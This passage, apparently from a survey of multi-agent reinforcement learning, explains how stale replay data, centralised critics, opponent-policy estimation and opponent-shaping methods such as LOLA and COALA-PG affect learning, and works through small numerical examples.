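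The second method, *differentiable inter-agent learning* (DIAL), gives the sender more direct feedback. During training, the message is a real number that passes from the sender's network into the receiver's, so the training procedure can calculate how a small change in the message would affect the receiver's error and adjust the sender's weights accordingly. The channel also adds noise, which pushes messages towards two separate groups of values. After training, the agents round each message to 0 or 1 and choose their actions separately.

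One test used a riddle about prisoners who can communicate only through a light switch. Each day a randomly chosen prisoner visits the room with the switch and may announce that everyone has been there. The team earns 1 if that is true and -1 if it is false. With three prisoners, RIAL and DIAL both learned an optimal policy within 5,000 episodes, with or without shared parameters. With four, DIAL with shared parameters did best, and RIAL with separate networks did no better than agents that could not communicate. DIAL also did much better than RIAL in two games with handwritten digits, one of which RIAL failed to learn.

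"Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning" describes disabling experience replay as essential for performance. But its experiments compare RIAL, DIAL and agents without communication, so they do not show how much disabling replay helped. Training still needed varied experience, so the agents ran 32 episodes in parallel to stabilise learning. Running episodes in parallel is easy in a simulator but not with a single team of robots.

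### Keeping only recent data

A less drastic remedy is to keep the buffer short enough that data from old policies drops out. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) gave each of two independent deep Q-learners a buffer that constantly replaced old transitions with new ones, so that the network could adapt as the other agent learned. The buffer held 100,000 transitions by default, or 100 episodes, while training in one of their games lasted 40 million steps.

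Leibo and colleagues also tried a buffer ten times larger. In a game of gathering apples, where agents can fire a beam that temporarily removes a rival, agents with the larger buffer fired less often. In a hunting game, the larger buffer led to fewer captures by a lone wolf and more by the pair. The researchers suggest that a larger buffer gives an agent more experience of the other's policy, which makes it easier to dodge the beam or coordinate a hunt. The larger buffer was therefore not simply harmful, even though more of its contents were out of date. However, the study measured aggression and cooperation, not the accuracy of the agents' value estimates.

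After the partner switches in the coordination game, a buffer of 1,000 rounds cuts the delay from 75,000 rounds to 750. But if the agent tries B only once in twenty rounds, the buffer holds about fifty examples of B. With a shorter buffer, the agent would react faster but have even fewer examples.

### Reweighting old samples

Foerster, Nardelli and colleagues (2017), in *Stabilising Experience Replay for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, wanted to keep a large buffer and correct for its age. Their first method uses *importance weights*, a standard statistical technique for estimating an average under one distribution from samples drawn under another. When an agent stores a transition, it also stores the probability with which the other agents chose their actions. When it replays the transition, it multiplies the squared error by

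$$w = \frac{\pi_{-i}^{\text{now}}(a_{-i} \mid s)}{\pi_{-i}^{\text{then}}(a_{-i} \mid s)}$$

An old transition counts for more if the other agents would now be more likely to take the same actions, and for less if they would be less likely.

In the coordination game, the weight is $0.2/0.9$ for an old round in which the partner played A and $0.8/0.1$ for one in which it played B. For 1,000 old rounds, that gives:

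| Partner's action | Number of rounds | Weight of each | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 0.22 | 200 |
| B | 100 | 8 | 800 |

If the agent played A in all of these rounds, it earned 10 in each of the first 900 and nothing in the rest. The weighted average is $10 \times 200/1000 = 2$, which is the correct value against the new partner. If it played B throughout, the weighted average is $6 \times 800/1000 = 4.8$, which is also correct.

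The drawback is that 100 rounds now carry 80% of the weight, so the estimate depends heavily on a few samples. A common measure of the loss is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted samples that would give about the same precision:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum w\right)^2}{\sum w^2} = \frac{1000^2}{6444} \approx 155$$

With several partners, their weights multiply. If two independent partners each changed in this way, 1,000 old samples would be worth about 24, and with three partners they would be worth about 4.

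Limiting the weights reduces this problem but brings back some of the old bias. Foerster and colleagues kept the weights between 0.01 and 2. In the coordination game, this limit cuts the weight of 8 to 2. The estimates from the old rounds alone are then 5 for A and 3 for B, which favours the wrong action. If half the buffer is new, the estimates are about 2.9 for A and 4.3 for B, so the agent would choose correctly but underestimate B's advantage.

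To compute the numerator, an agent must know how its partners would act in the old situation under their current policies, so this is a method for centralised training. The correction is exact only if every agent sees the full state. Otherwise, each partner acts on its own history of observations, which depends on everyone's earlier policies, and the weights are only approximate.

### Labelling old samples

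The second method leaves the old data unchanged and gives the network information about the data's age. An agent's action values would stop shifting if they took the other agents' policies as an input, and an earlier method, hyper Q-learning, used estimates of those policies in this way. When the policies are neural networks, they are far too large to add to every observation, but Foerster and colleagues pointed out that the learner needs to distinguish only the policies that occur in its buffer. Those policies lie along the single path that training has followed, so a marker of the position on that path may be enough.

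Their *training-stage fingerprint* consists of two numbers, the training iteration and the exploration rate $\epsilon$, which is the probability of a random action. The agent adds both to its observation. (Some later methods use "fingerprint" for an agent's current action probabilities, sent to others as a message.)

Suppose we label rounds of the coordination game 1 before the partner's switch and 2 after it. A network that receives the label can learn values of 9 for A and 0.6 for B under label 1, and 2 for A and 4.8 for B under label 2. After the switch, the agent acts with label 2, so it picks B. No sample needs a weight of 8, and in a richer game the network could still learn from the old samples whatever has not changed, such as how the agent's own movements work.

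However, the label records only the time, not how the partner was behaving then. Just after the switch, the buffer has no rounds with label 2, so the network can only extrapolate from label 1 and will keep predicting about 9 for A until new rounds come in. The fingerprint keeps old and new data distinct, but the agent still has to learn what its partner now does. The same labels could also correspond to quite different policies in another training run, so they would not help the agent predict what an unfamiliar partner will do.

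Another difficulty Foerster and colleagues mention is that the iteration number keeps rising after the policies have settled. The values stay the same, so the network has to learn that many different iteration numbers mean the same thing.

### The StarCraft experiments

They tested both methods on small battles in the strategy game StarCraft, with three marines against three and five against five. Each agent controlled one marine, saw only the part of the map around it, and could move, attack a chosen enemy, stop or do nothing. The team's reward was the damage it inflicted at each step, plus its remaining health at the end. The game's built-in program controlled the enemy and always attacked, so only the agents on one side were learning.

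Training lasted 2,500 episodes. The exploration rate fell from 1 to 0.02 over the first 1,500 and then stayed there, so only the iteration number distinguished newer data from older in the last 1,000. The agents trained with no replay, with ordinary replay, with importance weights, with fingerprints, or with both corrections. Each version used either a feed-forward network, which sees only the current observation, or a recurrent one.

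Agents without replay did worst in every setting. As exploration faded, their networks were fitted to the few situations the current policy produced. An occasional random action then led to situations whose values had long gone without an update, and learning from those values could damage the policy. Ordinary replay did better despite its outdated data, so at least in this task, misleading experience was better than very little experience. This counts against switching replay off as a general rule.

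Foerster and colleagues published the results as learning curves. Compared with ordinary replay, the corrections had these effects:

| Battle | Network | Importance weights | Fingerprints |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 against 3 | Feed-forward | Small gain | Large gain |
| 3 against 3 | Recurrent | No gain | No gain |
| 5 against 5 | Feed-forward | Small gain | Large gain |
| 5 against 5 | Recurrent | No gain | Smaller gain |

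Using both corrections together was no better than using fingerprints alone.

Importance weights helped little because good play in StarCraft requires nearly deterministic policies. Late in training, a teammate almost always takes the action it rates highest, so any other action in a stored transition has a tiny probability under its current policy. Most weights fell to about $\epsilon$ (0.02 by the end of training) or below, and only a few samples in the large buffer had much influence on learning. Foerster and colleagues expected the weights to behave better in tasks where agents can keep exploring and still perform well.

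The recurrent networks needed less help because they could partly infer an episode's age from the behaviour in it. If the marines move at random, the episode is probably from early in training. A feed-forward network receives only one moment at a time, so it cannot make this inference. To check whether the recurrent networks did, the researchers fitted a linear model that predicted $\epsilon$ from a network's internal memory halfway through an episode. It predicted fairly well even for a network trained without fingerprints, and better for one trained with them. The inference was possible because early and late behaviour looked so different. In the coordination game, where a stored round consists of one action from each agent, memory within an episode would not help.

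### Replaying the same moments

Agents with separate buffers can also learn mismatched actions because they sample different rounds, regardless of how old the data is. Suppose the buffers in the coordination game contain some rounds in which both agents played A and some in which both played B. If one agent happens to draw mostly A rounds and the other mostly B rounds, one learns to play A and the other learns to play B, so they earn nothing together even though each learned from successful rounds.

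In *Deep Decentralized Multi-task Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, Omidshafiei, Pazis and colleagues (2017) used a similar example to argue for synchronised sampling. In their *concurrent experience replay trajectories*, each agent stores only its own observations, actions and rewards, indexed by episode and time step, whereas in some later methods each agent keeps its own copy of everyone's experience. The agents agree on a common random seed before training, so they always draw the same episodes and starting steps without exchanging messages. When several good combinations of actions exist, this makes the agents more likely to settle on the same one.

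Synchronised sampling does not solve the problem of old data, since an episode from an early policy is equally old for every agent. Omidshafiei and colleagues dealt with changing teammates by using *hysteretic* learners, which apply a smaller learning rate when a result is worse than expected, because the cause may be a teammate's random exploration. In the coordination game, if that rate is 0.4 times the normal one, the estimates against the new partner settle at about 3.8 for A and 5.5 for B, instead of 2 and 4.8. The agent still makes the right choice, but it overestimates both values. It would also take longer to detect a permanent change in its partner.

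In the experiments, agents moved around a grid whose edges wrapped around, and the team received a reward of 1 only if it caught all the targets at the same time. With two agents and one target on an 8 by 8 grid, hysteretic learners averaged 0.76 and ordinary learners 0.05. With two targets and a 30% failure rate in observing them, ordinary learners became unstable on a 5 by 5 grid and learned nothing on larger ones, while hysteretic learners succeeded on grids up to 7 by 7. These comparisons varied the learning rate but not the sampling, so the case for synchronised replay rests mainly on the two-action example.

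### Routers that learn to forward packets

The same trouble may appear outside games. In *Analysis of Independent Learning in Network Agents*, Tayeen, Biswal and colleagues (2022) tried independent deep Q-learning on a simulated computer network with 11 routers. Four of the routers were learning agents, each choosing between two outgoing links for the packets it received. Their reward was higher when replies came back quickly and packets did not have to be resent. Even with only one user requesting data from one source, a standard rule that always takes the fastest link achieved 10% to 36% more throughput than the learning agents.

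To look for the cause, Tayeen and colleagues trained the agents with and without a replay buffer. Without the buffer, the reward of the router they tracked swung widely from episode to episode. The buffer made the reward steadier, but it did not rise as training went on. They tried several buffer sizes and found the buffer hard to tune. In a separate test, that router's reward was lower and less stable when a second router was learning alongside it than when it trained alone.

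Both results fit the idea that a buffer steadies learning but slows an agent's response to its partners. But the study did not compare buffers with one learner and then with two, so it cannot show that the second learner caused the buffer's poor results. Delayed feedback may also have caused them. More than half of the measured delays exceeded 300 milliseconds, so routers often had to make their next decision before receiving the outcome of the last one.

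### Remedies in 2025 and 2026

Many researchers still use ordinary replay. In *Emergent Coordination and Phase Structure in Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), all agents share one network and a buffer of 100,000 transitions. Each observation has a label for the agent it came from, but the paper describes no label for the stage of training. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2025) also uses ordinary replay with independent learners. One version adds agents to the team one at a time, so each new agent joins partners that have already trained.

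Small buffers and training without replay are also still used, though not always because of old data. *Path Planning through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Dynamic Environments* (2025) uses a buffer of 1,000 transitions for some of its set-ups and empties it whenever it fills. It omits replay when many agents learn together, but cites the computation that separate buffers require.

Fingerprints are still part of standard teaching. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, warns that replay is more dangerous with several learners and presents fingerprints as one remedy. Newer work tries to measure the change directly. *Sample Efficient Experience Replay in Non-stationary Environments* (2025) presents a single-agent method that chooses which samples to replay partly by how much the environment has changed. It reports an 11.54% improvement over the best existing replay methods on four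 simulated control tasks. *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies change detection to teams. In the coordination game, an agent that could detect its partner's switch could discard exactly the rounds before it.

Mahlau, Schier and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Inverse Design in Photonic Integrated Circuits*, compared three ways of handling old data. The task was to design components for chips that compute with light. Each agent decides whether one tiny cell contains material or air, and all agents receive the same score for the finished design. The independent Q-learners used a small buffer to limit the bias from stale experience. The second method learned only from fresh data and used probability ratios to correct for recent changes in each agent's own policy, but not in its partners' policies. The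 third method kept every past design and trained a critic that took all the agents' choices as input. This critic's samples never go out of date, because a given design always gets the same score.

| Method | Score with 400 agents | Score with 27,040 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Independent Q-learning, small buffer | 80.9 | 53.7 |
| Fresh data only | 91.7 | 69.8 |
| Full buffer, critic sees all actions | 88.6 | 89.0 |

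The two columns come from different design tasks, so only scores within a column are comparable. The methods also explore differently, which Mahlau and colleagues think partly explains the Q-learners' weaker results. They attribute the third method's lead on large designs to the full buffer. It could use that buffer safely because its critic received every agent's actions as input, and because the task has only one state, so there are no later decisions whose value could change.

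## Critics that see every agent, and estimates of the others' policies, from 2017

The critic in the photonics experiment could learn from old designs because its input included every agent's choice. *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (Lowe, Wu and colleagues, 2017) had already used this kind of critic for tasks with many steps, in a method called multi-agent deep deterministic policy gradient (MADDPG).

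### One actor and one critic per agent

MADDPG extends DDPG, a single-agent method for continuous actions, such as how hard to push. A DDPG actor outputs one action instead of a probability distribution over actions. Training uses the slope of the critic's value estimate at that action to adjust the actor toward actions with higher estimated value.

With $N$ agents, each agent $i$ has its own actor $\mu_i$, whose input is the agent's own observation $o_i$. It also has its own critic $Q_i$, whose inputs are all the agents' actions and some state information $x$, typically everyone's observations. Training repeats these steps:

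1. Every agent takes the action $\mu_i(o_i)$ plus some random noise for exploration.
2. The joint transition goes into a shared replay buffer, which in the experiments held a million of them.
3. For each agent, the algorithm draws a batch of joint transitions and computes a target value for each:

$$y = r_i + \gamma\, Q_i'(x', a_1', \dots, a_N'), \qquad a_j' = \mu_j'(o_j')$$

Here $Q_i'$ and $\mu_j'$ are target networks, and $x'$ and $o_j'$ come from the next time step.

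4. The critic's weights change to reduce the squared error $(Q_i(x, a_1, \dots, a_N) - y)^2$.
5. The actor's weights $\theta_i$ change in the direction

$$\nabla_{\theta_i} J \approx \frac{1}{S} \sum \nabla_{\theta_i}\, \mu_i(o_i)\; \nabla_{a_i} Q_i(x, a_1, \dots, a_N)\Big|_{a_i = \mu_i(o_i)}$$

where the sum runs over the $S$ samples in the batch.

6. Every target network moves 1% of the way towards the current network.

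After training, the agents keep only their actors. Because each agent has its own critic, the agents can also have conflicting rewards. COMA, a method from the same period, trains one critic for the whole team. Papoudakis and colleagues explain that COMA works out how much an agent contributed by comparing the value of its action with the average value of its alternatives, keeping its teammates' actions fixed.

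### Speakers, listeners and decoys

Lowe and colleagues tested MADDPG on small tasks in a two-dimensional world. In one, a listener has to reach one of three coloured landmarks, but only a speaker, which cannot move, knows which one. After 25,000 training episodes, MADDPG's listener reached the target in 84.0% of episodes and DDPG's in 32.0%. Four other standard methods, including deep Q-learning, reached it in 13.6% to 24.8%. Their listeners learned to ignore the speaker and go to the middle of the landmarks. Lowe and colleagues suspect that the feedback was too inconsistent, since a speaker that names the right colour still loses reward if the listener goes the wrong way.

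In another task, two agents try to reach a target landmark while keeping an adversary away from it. The adversary does not know which of the two landmarks is the target, so the agents do best by covering both.

| Agents trained with | Adversary trained with | Agents reach target | Adversary reaches target |
|---|---|---|---|
| MADDPG | MADDPG | 94.4% | 39.2% |
| MADDPG | DDPG | 92.2% | 16.4% |
| DDPG | MADDPG | 68.9% | 59.0% |
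| DDPG | DDPG | 74.7% | 38.6% |

The gains were smaller when agents had to spread out over several landmarks without colliding. With three agents, MADDPG had 44% fewer collisions than DDPG (0.209 per episode against 0.375). With six, it had 14% fewer, and the agents' average distance from the landmarks was almost the same under both methods. These figures come from only three training runs per method, compared with ten for the two tasks above.

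MADDPG and DDPG differ mainly in what the critic receives, so these results are good evidence that the extra inputs helped. The results do not show whether the inputs helped by making old data safer to use, by making feedback less noisy, or both.

Lowe and colleagues also trained each agent with several policies, one picked at random for each episode, so that opponents could not adapt too closely to any one of them. In the decoy task, an adversary trained this way spent 5.55 frames at the target against single-policy agents, compared with 4.25 for a single-policy adversary.

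### The next state stays put, but its value moves

The main argument for MADDPG is that once we know everyone's actions, the others' policies no longer affect what happens next:

$$p(s' \mid s, a_1, \dots, a_N, \pi_1, \dots, \pi_N) = p(s' \mid s, a_1, \dots, a_N)$$

This is correct, and it makes the shared buffer much safer, because a joint transition includes the partners' actions and therefore remains a fair sample of how the environment behaves. The target in step 3 also takes the next actions from recent policies, so it does not depend on what the partners did next when the transition was stored.

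Many later descriptions make a stronger claim. Papoudakis and colleagues write that each MADDPG agent "perceives the environment as stationary", and *A Review of Cooperative Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) concludes that a critic with full information no longer faces non-stationarity. *Policy Distillation and Value Matching in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) writes this as an equation, in which the critic's value for given observations and actions is the same at all times.

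That equation is false in most tasks with more than one step. Suppose two robots push open the heavy door, earn nothing for it, and then play one round of the coordination game on the other side, with a discount factor of 0.9. If the first robot plays A and its partner plays A with probability 0.9, the game is worth 9, so pushing the door together is worth $0.9 \times 9 = 8.1$. If the partner's probability of A falls to 0.2, the same push is worth $0.9 \times 2 = 1.8$. The door opens as before and the critic receives the same inputs, but the correct output has changed because it depends on what the partner will do later.

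Lyu, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Contrasting Centralized and Decentralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, argue that any critic's estimates are partly out of date whenever policies change, whether it receives everyone's actions or only one agent's. They still expect a centralised critic to handle these changes better, because the partners' current actions add no noise to its targets. *Dealing with Non-Stationarity in MARL via Trust-Region Decomposition* (2021) is more pessimistic about centralised critics. It argues that they receive only samples of the other agents' behaviour, so they need many more samples when those agents' policies change sharply and often.

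Target networks slow the movement of the critic's targets but do not stop it. A target network that moves 1% of the way toward the current network at each update takes 69 updates to cover half the distance, assuming the current network has stopped changing. The targets are therefore steadier, but they are based on slightly outdated policies.

Old data can also mislead the actor. In step 5, the algorithm recomputes agent $i$'s action but takes the other agents' actions from the buffer. Suppose the critic has learned all four payoffs of the coordination game perfectly, and half the buffer again dates from before the partner's switch from A to B. Averaged over that buffer, the critic's values are higher for A, so the update pushes the actor towards A even though B is now better. The independent learner made the same mistake with the same buffer, but here it happens even with an accurate critic.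 Recomputing the other agents' actions from their current policies would fix this problem.

### Does the wider view help the actor?

Lowe and colleagues' second reason for giving the critic every agent's actions was to make learning less noisy. Suppose $N$ agents each choose 0 or 1 at random and earn a reward only if all choose 1. They prove that a gradient estimated from one round points in the right direction with probability $0.5^N$. With ten agents, that is about one round in a thousand, and the agents learn nothing from the others. Lowe and colleagues argue that giving the critic all the actions removes much of the uncertainty.

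Lyu and colleagues show that this uncertainty returns when the actor learns. In the coordination game, suppose the partner plays A with probability 0.9. A critic that receives only the agent's own action learns that A is worth 9 and always gives the actor that value. A centralised critic gives 10 in nine rounds out of ten and 0 otherwise. Both average 9, but the variance is 9 with the centralised critic and 0 with the other. They prove that, once both critics have converged, the actor's expected gradient is the same with either one, and the gradient's variance is at least as high with the centralised critic.

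A centralised critic does not necessarily help agents find a better equilibrium. In Claus and Boutilier's climbing game, the critic quickly learns that the best pair of actions is worth 11, but each actor still learns to avoid its own action in that pair because that action does badly against a random partner. In 50 runs per method, agents with centralised or decentralised critics settled on a pair worth 5, while a central controller always found the best pair.

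In larger tasks, including StarCraft battles, the two types of critic usually performed about the same, and in a few the centralised critic did worse. In one task where it did worse, two agents choose between two doors, one of which hides a tiger. They can listen for it first, at a penalty, and they do best if they open the safe door together. Agents with the centralised critic learned to skip listening and immediately open a door they had settled on. In a task where agents must catch a target at the same moment, the centralised critic fell further behind as the grid grew from 4 by 4 to 12 by 12.

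These proofs assume fresh data and fully trained critics, so they do not cover MADDPG, which learns from a replay buffer. With old data, a critic that receives only one agent's actions would average over policies that the other agents no longer follow. Lyu and colleagues' results are therefore evidence against the idea that a centralised critic improves coordination by itself, but not against using one to make learning from replayed data more reliable.

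Many centralised critics receive the true state of the environment, which the actors never see. *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lyu, Baisero and colleagues, 2024) shows that relying on the state alone can bias the actor's training. For one pair of policies in the tiger task, a critic that receives only the state assigns listening a value of −18.175, wherever the tiger is and whatever the agents have heard. But once both agents have heard the tiger on the left twice, they are almost certain to open the right-hand door and earn 20, so the true value of listening is well above zero. Lyu and colleagues recommend giving the critic both the state and the agents' histories. Where centralised training is difficult or impossible, they advise using a separate critic for each agent.

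Another problem is that each critic's input grows with the number of agents. If each agent has ten numbers in its observation and two in its action, each critic has 36 inputs with three agents and 360 with 30. The total across all critics rises from 108 to 10,800. Lowe and colleagues suggested that a critic could consider only nearby agents, but did not test this.

According to Amato, MADDPG is no longer widely used, although many later methods use its centralised critic. MD-MADDPG extends MADDPG with a memory that the agents share.

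### Estimating a partner's policy from its actions

To compute its target, a MADDPG critic needs the other agents' current policies, because it has to know what they would do next. In a simulator this is easy. For other cases, Lowe and colleagues let each agent $i$ learn an estimate $\hat\mu_i^j$ of every other agent $j$'s policy by minimising

$$L = -\mathbb{E}_{o_j, a_j}\left[\log \hat\mu_i^j(a_j \mid o_j) + \lambda H(\hat\mu_i^j)\right]$$

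The first term rewards the estimate for giving high probability to the actions that agent $j$ actually took. The second discourages overconfidence by rewarding entropy, $H$, which measures how spread out the probabilities are. The entropy term's weight, $\lambda$, was only 0.001. Just before each critic update, the estimate takes one gradient step on agent $j$'s latest samples in the buffer, which helps it follow a policy that is still changing. A slowly updated copy of the estimate then replaces agent $j$'s real policy in the critic's target.

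Lowe and colleagues tested policy estimates with the speaker and listener. They measured the estimates' error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two policies give the same probabilities. The speaker's estimate of the listener's policy remained fairly far from the real one. Even so, the agents succeeded as often as agents that knew each other's policies, and learned at nearly the same speed.

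The coordination game suggests how a poor estimate can be good enough. If the partner plays A with probability 0.2 and the agent estimates 0.3, the agent values A at 3 instead of 2 and B at 4.2 instead of 4.8, so it still correctly prefers B. With an estimate of 0.4, it would wrongly prefer A. Errors are harmless until they change which action looks best, and one task with two agents isn't enough to show how often that happens.

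To estimate agent $j$'s policy, agent $i$ must still receive agent $j$'s observations and actions, because the loss uses both. With 30 agents, each would need 29 estimates, or 870 in all. The method could still be useful when agents train separately and cannot send each other their policies.

### Anticipating the other agent's next update

Even a perfect estimate of a partner's policy becomes outdated when the partner learns. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) proposed LOLA, a method in which an agent also considers how the other agent is about to learn and how to influence that learning.

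Let $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ be the two agents' policy parameters and $V_1$ and $V_2$ their expected returns. An ordinary learner, which they call naive, raises $V_1(\theta_1, \theta_2)$ as if $\theta_2$ were fixed. A LOLA agent instead raises $V_1(\theta_1, \theta_2 + \Delta\theta_2)$, where $\Delta\theta_2 = \eta\nabla_{\theta_2} V_2$ is the step it expects the other agent to take. For small steps, its own update is

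$$\Delta\theta_1 = h\left[\nabla_{\theta_1} V_1 + \eta\,\left(\nabla_{\theta_2} V_1\right)^{\top} \nabla_{\theta_1}\nabla_{\theta_2} V_2\right]$$

where $h$ is its step size. The first term is ordinary gradient ascent. In the second, $\nabla_{\theta_1}\nabla_{\theta_2} V_2$ measures how a change in the first agent's policy would alter the second agent's next step, and $\nabla_{\theta_2} V_1$ measures what that would be worth to the first agent. An earlier method by Zhang and Lesser also predicted the other agent's step but only responded to it, without trying to change it.

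Matching pennies shows what the extra term does. With $x$ and $y$ again as the distances from equilibrium, $V_1 = 4xy$ and $V_2 = -4xy$. If both players use LOLA, their updates are

$$\Delta x = h\,(4y - 16\eta x), \qquad \Delta y = h\,(-4x - 16\eta y)$$

Both new terms pull the players towards the centre. One step multiplies their squared distance from it by $(1 - 16h\eta)^2 + 16h^2$. With $h = \eta = 0.05$, the squared distance shrinks by about 4%, whereas it grew by 4% for naive players with the same step size. A player that leans towards heads may win more now, but it becomes easier to exploit after the opponent's next update, and LOLA takes that into account.

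Foerster and colleagues' main test was the iterated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose each round whether to cooperate or defect. Both get −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 0 and the other gets −3. Defecting always gives a higher reward in a single round, but repeated play allows strategies such as *tit-for-tat*, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. Each policy consisted of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round.

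| Both players | Gradients | Played tit-for-tat | Average reward per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Exact | 20.8% | −1.98 |
| LOLA | Exact | 81.0% | −1.06 |
| Naive | Estimated from play | 20.0% | −1.98 |
| LOLA | Estimated from play | 66.4% | −1.17 |

These figures summarise 50 training runs. In a separate comparison, a LOLA player averaged −1.28 against a naive player, which averaged −1.54. Both did better than two naive players paired together, which averaged −1.99 each. A player therefore gains by switching to LOLA whichever method the other uses.

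### The price of looking inside the opponent

A LOLA agent needs the other agent's parameters to compute the second term. Agents rarely have these outside a simulator, especially when they are rivals. Foerster and colleagues therefore let each agent estimate the other's parameters from its actions, and tested this in a game where two agents collect red and blue coins. An agent earns a point for any coin it takes, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2 points. Naive agents took coins indiscriminately. LOLA agents picked their own colour about 80% of the time when they knew each other's parameters, and about 60% when they had to estimate them.

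Estimating the other agent's policy hurt performance much more here than in MADDPG's speaker and listener task. One likely reason is that MADDPG uses the estimate only to predict actions, whereas LOLA also uses it to predict how the other agent's network will change. Many different sets of weights produce the same actions, so an agent cannot work out the other's actual weights from its actions.

LOLA also assumes that the other agent is a naive learner. *COLA* (2022) points out that this assumption is false when two LOLA agents meet. Each expects to shape the other without being shaped in return, which may be why LOLA can move away from stable solutions. Papoudakis and colleagues describe an earlier remedy, stable opponent shaping, which balances LOLA against Zhang and Lesser's method and has a convergence guarantee.

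*LOQA* (2024) avoids predicting parameter updates. It assumes that the opponent chooses actions according to its estimates of their value, which the agent can influence through its own behaviour. After 7,000 training iterations, its agents played something close to tit-for-tat. *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents* (2024) objects that LOQA has only been shown to shape other LOQA agents, and instead proposes rewarding an agent for influencing its opponent's action values.

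### Watching the other agent learn

Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, removed the need for the opponent's parameters. Their agent plays a long series of games against the same opponent and remembers all of them. A naive opponent updates its policy after each game, so the agent can see how its behaviour affects what the opponent learns. If the opponent's learning rule stays fixed, the whole series is an ordinary single-agent problem, with the opponent's learning as part of the environment.

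In practice, a naive opponent learns from a batch of $B$ games played in parallel. One action therefore has only a small effect on its next update, of order $1/B$, but that update changes how it plays in all $B$ games afterwards. The method, COALA-PG, credits an action in game $b$ with

$$\frac{1}{B}\sum_{\text{rest of this game}} r^{b} \;+\; \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b'=1}^{B}\;\sum_{\text{all later games}} r^{b'}$$

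and adds up the resulting gradients over the batch. M-FOS, an earlier method that also does without the opponent's parameters, gives the current game too much weight. When Meulemans and colleagues trained the same network with each rule in the prisoner's dilemma, COALA-PG agents learned to cooperate with each other and M-FOS agents learned to defect.

Who the agents trained with mattered just as much. Learning-aware agents that trained only against naive learners became extortionate, making cooperation the naive learner's best option while keeping the larger share of the reward. When two extortionate agents met, each pushed the other to cooperate more, and both ended up cooperating. A mixed group of naive and learning-aware agents also learned to cooperate, but a group of only learning-aware agents stayed in mutual defection. None of the agents in that group updated between games, so they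 could not observe how their actions affected another agent's learning.

This also helps explain LOLA, in which an agent can simulate several of its opponent's naive updates instead of one. With few simulated steps, the simulated opponent is still close to the real one, which is also trying to shape the agent, and the two learn to cooperate. With many steps, the simulated opponent becomes a naive learner, so both agents try to extort each other and do badly.

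COALA-PG also worked in a harder game. Two players pick apples, which grow only if someone cleans a nearby river, and the players can temporarily freeze each other. COALA-PG agents earned more, shared the cleaning more evenly and froze each other less than agents trained by earlier methods. The neural-network experiments all used two-player games, with five training runs per method.

Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, used no special learning rules or naive learners. Each agent's network receives the history so far of a 100-round episode, so the agent can adapt to its opponent during the episode without changing its weights. Each agent played half its episodes against another learning agent and half against a fixed policy with five randomly chosen probabilities, without being told which kind of opponent it faced. Over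 ten training runs, agents learned to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, whether trained with a standard independent actor-critic method or with a new method that plans using a learned model of the game.

To find out why, Weis and colleagues broke the process into stages. An agent trained only against fixed policies learned to work out its opponent's strategy and respond to it within an episode. They then froze this agent and trained a new one against it, and the new agent learned to extort the frozen one. Finally, two extortionate agents trained against each other and became cooperative. Adaptation within an episode therefore served as the naive learner, while the much slower process of ordinary training taught each agent to exploit that adaptation.

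Agents that trained only with another learning agent ended up defecting. That test also left out the new method's initial training on random policies, so it does not isolate the effect of varied opponents for that method. In another test, agents also ended up defecting when they were told at the start of each episode either their opponent's five probabilities or that it was another learning agent. They no longer had to work out whom they were playing, so they had no reason to learn the adaptive behaviour that had led the others to cooperate. Knowing more about each other's policies can therefore make the outcome worse, at least between self-interested agents.

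## MD-MADDPG: a shared memory learned along with the policies, 2019

MADDPG agents share information only through their critics, so they cannot communicate once training ends. In *Improving Coordination in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning through Memory-driven Communication*, Pesce and Montana (2019) introduced memory-driven MADDPG (MD-MADDPG), which lets agents keep communicating through a shared memory. The memory is a list of numbers that every agent can read and overwrite, and nobody decides in advance what the numbers mean. The agents learn to read and write them while they learn their policies, which is what Pesce and Montana mean by concurrent learning.

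### Reading, writing and acting

Let $m$ be the current content of the memory, a list of $M$ numbers ($M = 200$ in the experiments). On its turn, agent $i$ performs four operations. Each agent has its own weights, written $W$ below, so two agents can interpret the same memory differently.

1. **Encoding.** A neural network turns the agent's observation $o_i$ into a list of features, $e_i$.
2. **Reading.** The agent computes a *context vector* $h_i$ from these features, and then a *read gate* $k_i$:

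$$h_i = W_i^h e_i, \qquad k_i = \sigma\left(W_i^k [e_i, h_i, m]\right), \qquad r_i = m \odot k_i$$

The square brackets join lists end to end, $\sigma$ maps each number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry. A gate value near 1 leaves a number almost unchanged, and a value near 0 reduces it to almost nothing. The agent reads the result, $r_i$.

3. **Writing.** The agent computes some candidate content $c_i$, with values between −1 and 1, an *input gate* $g_i$ and a *forget gate* $f_i$:

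$$c_i = \tanh\left(W_i^c [e_i, m]\right), \qquad g_i = \sigma\left(W_i^g [e_i, m]\right), \qquad f_i = \sigma\left(W_i^f [e_i, m]\right)$$

It then replaces the memory with

$$m' = g_i \odot c_i + f_i \odot m$$

4. **Acting.** A second network chooses the action from the features, what the agent read and what it has just written: $a_i = \varphi_i(e_i, r_i, m')$.

The writing step uses gates taken from the long short-term memory network (LSTM), a common recurrent network whose gates control what it keeps from one step to the next.

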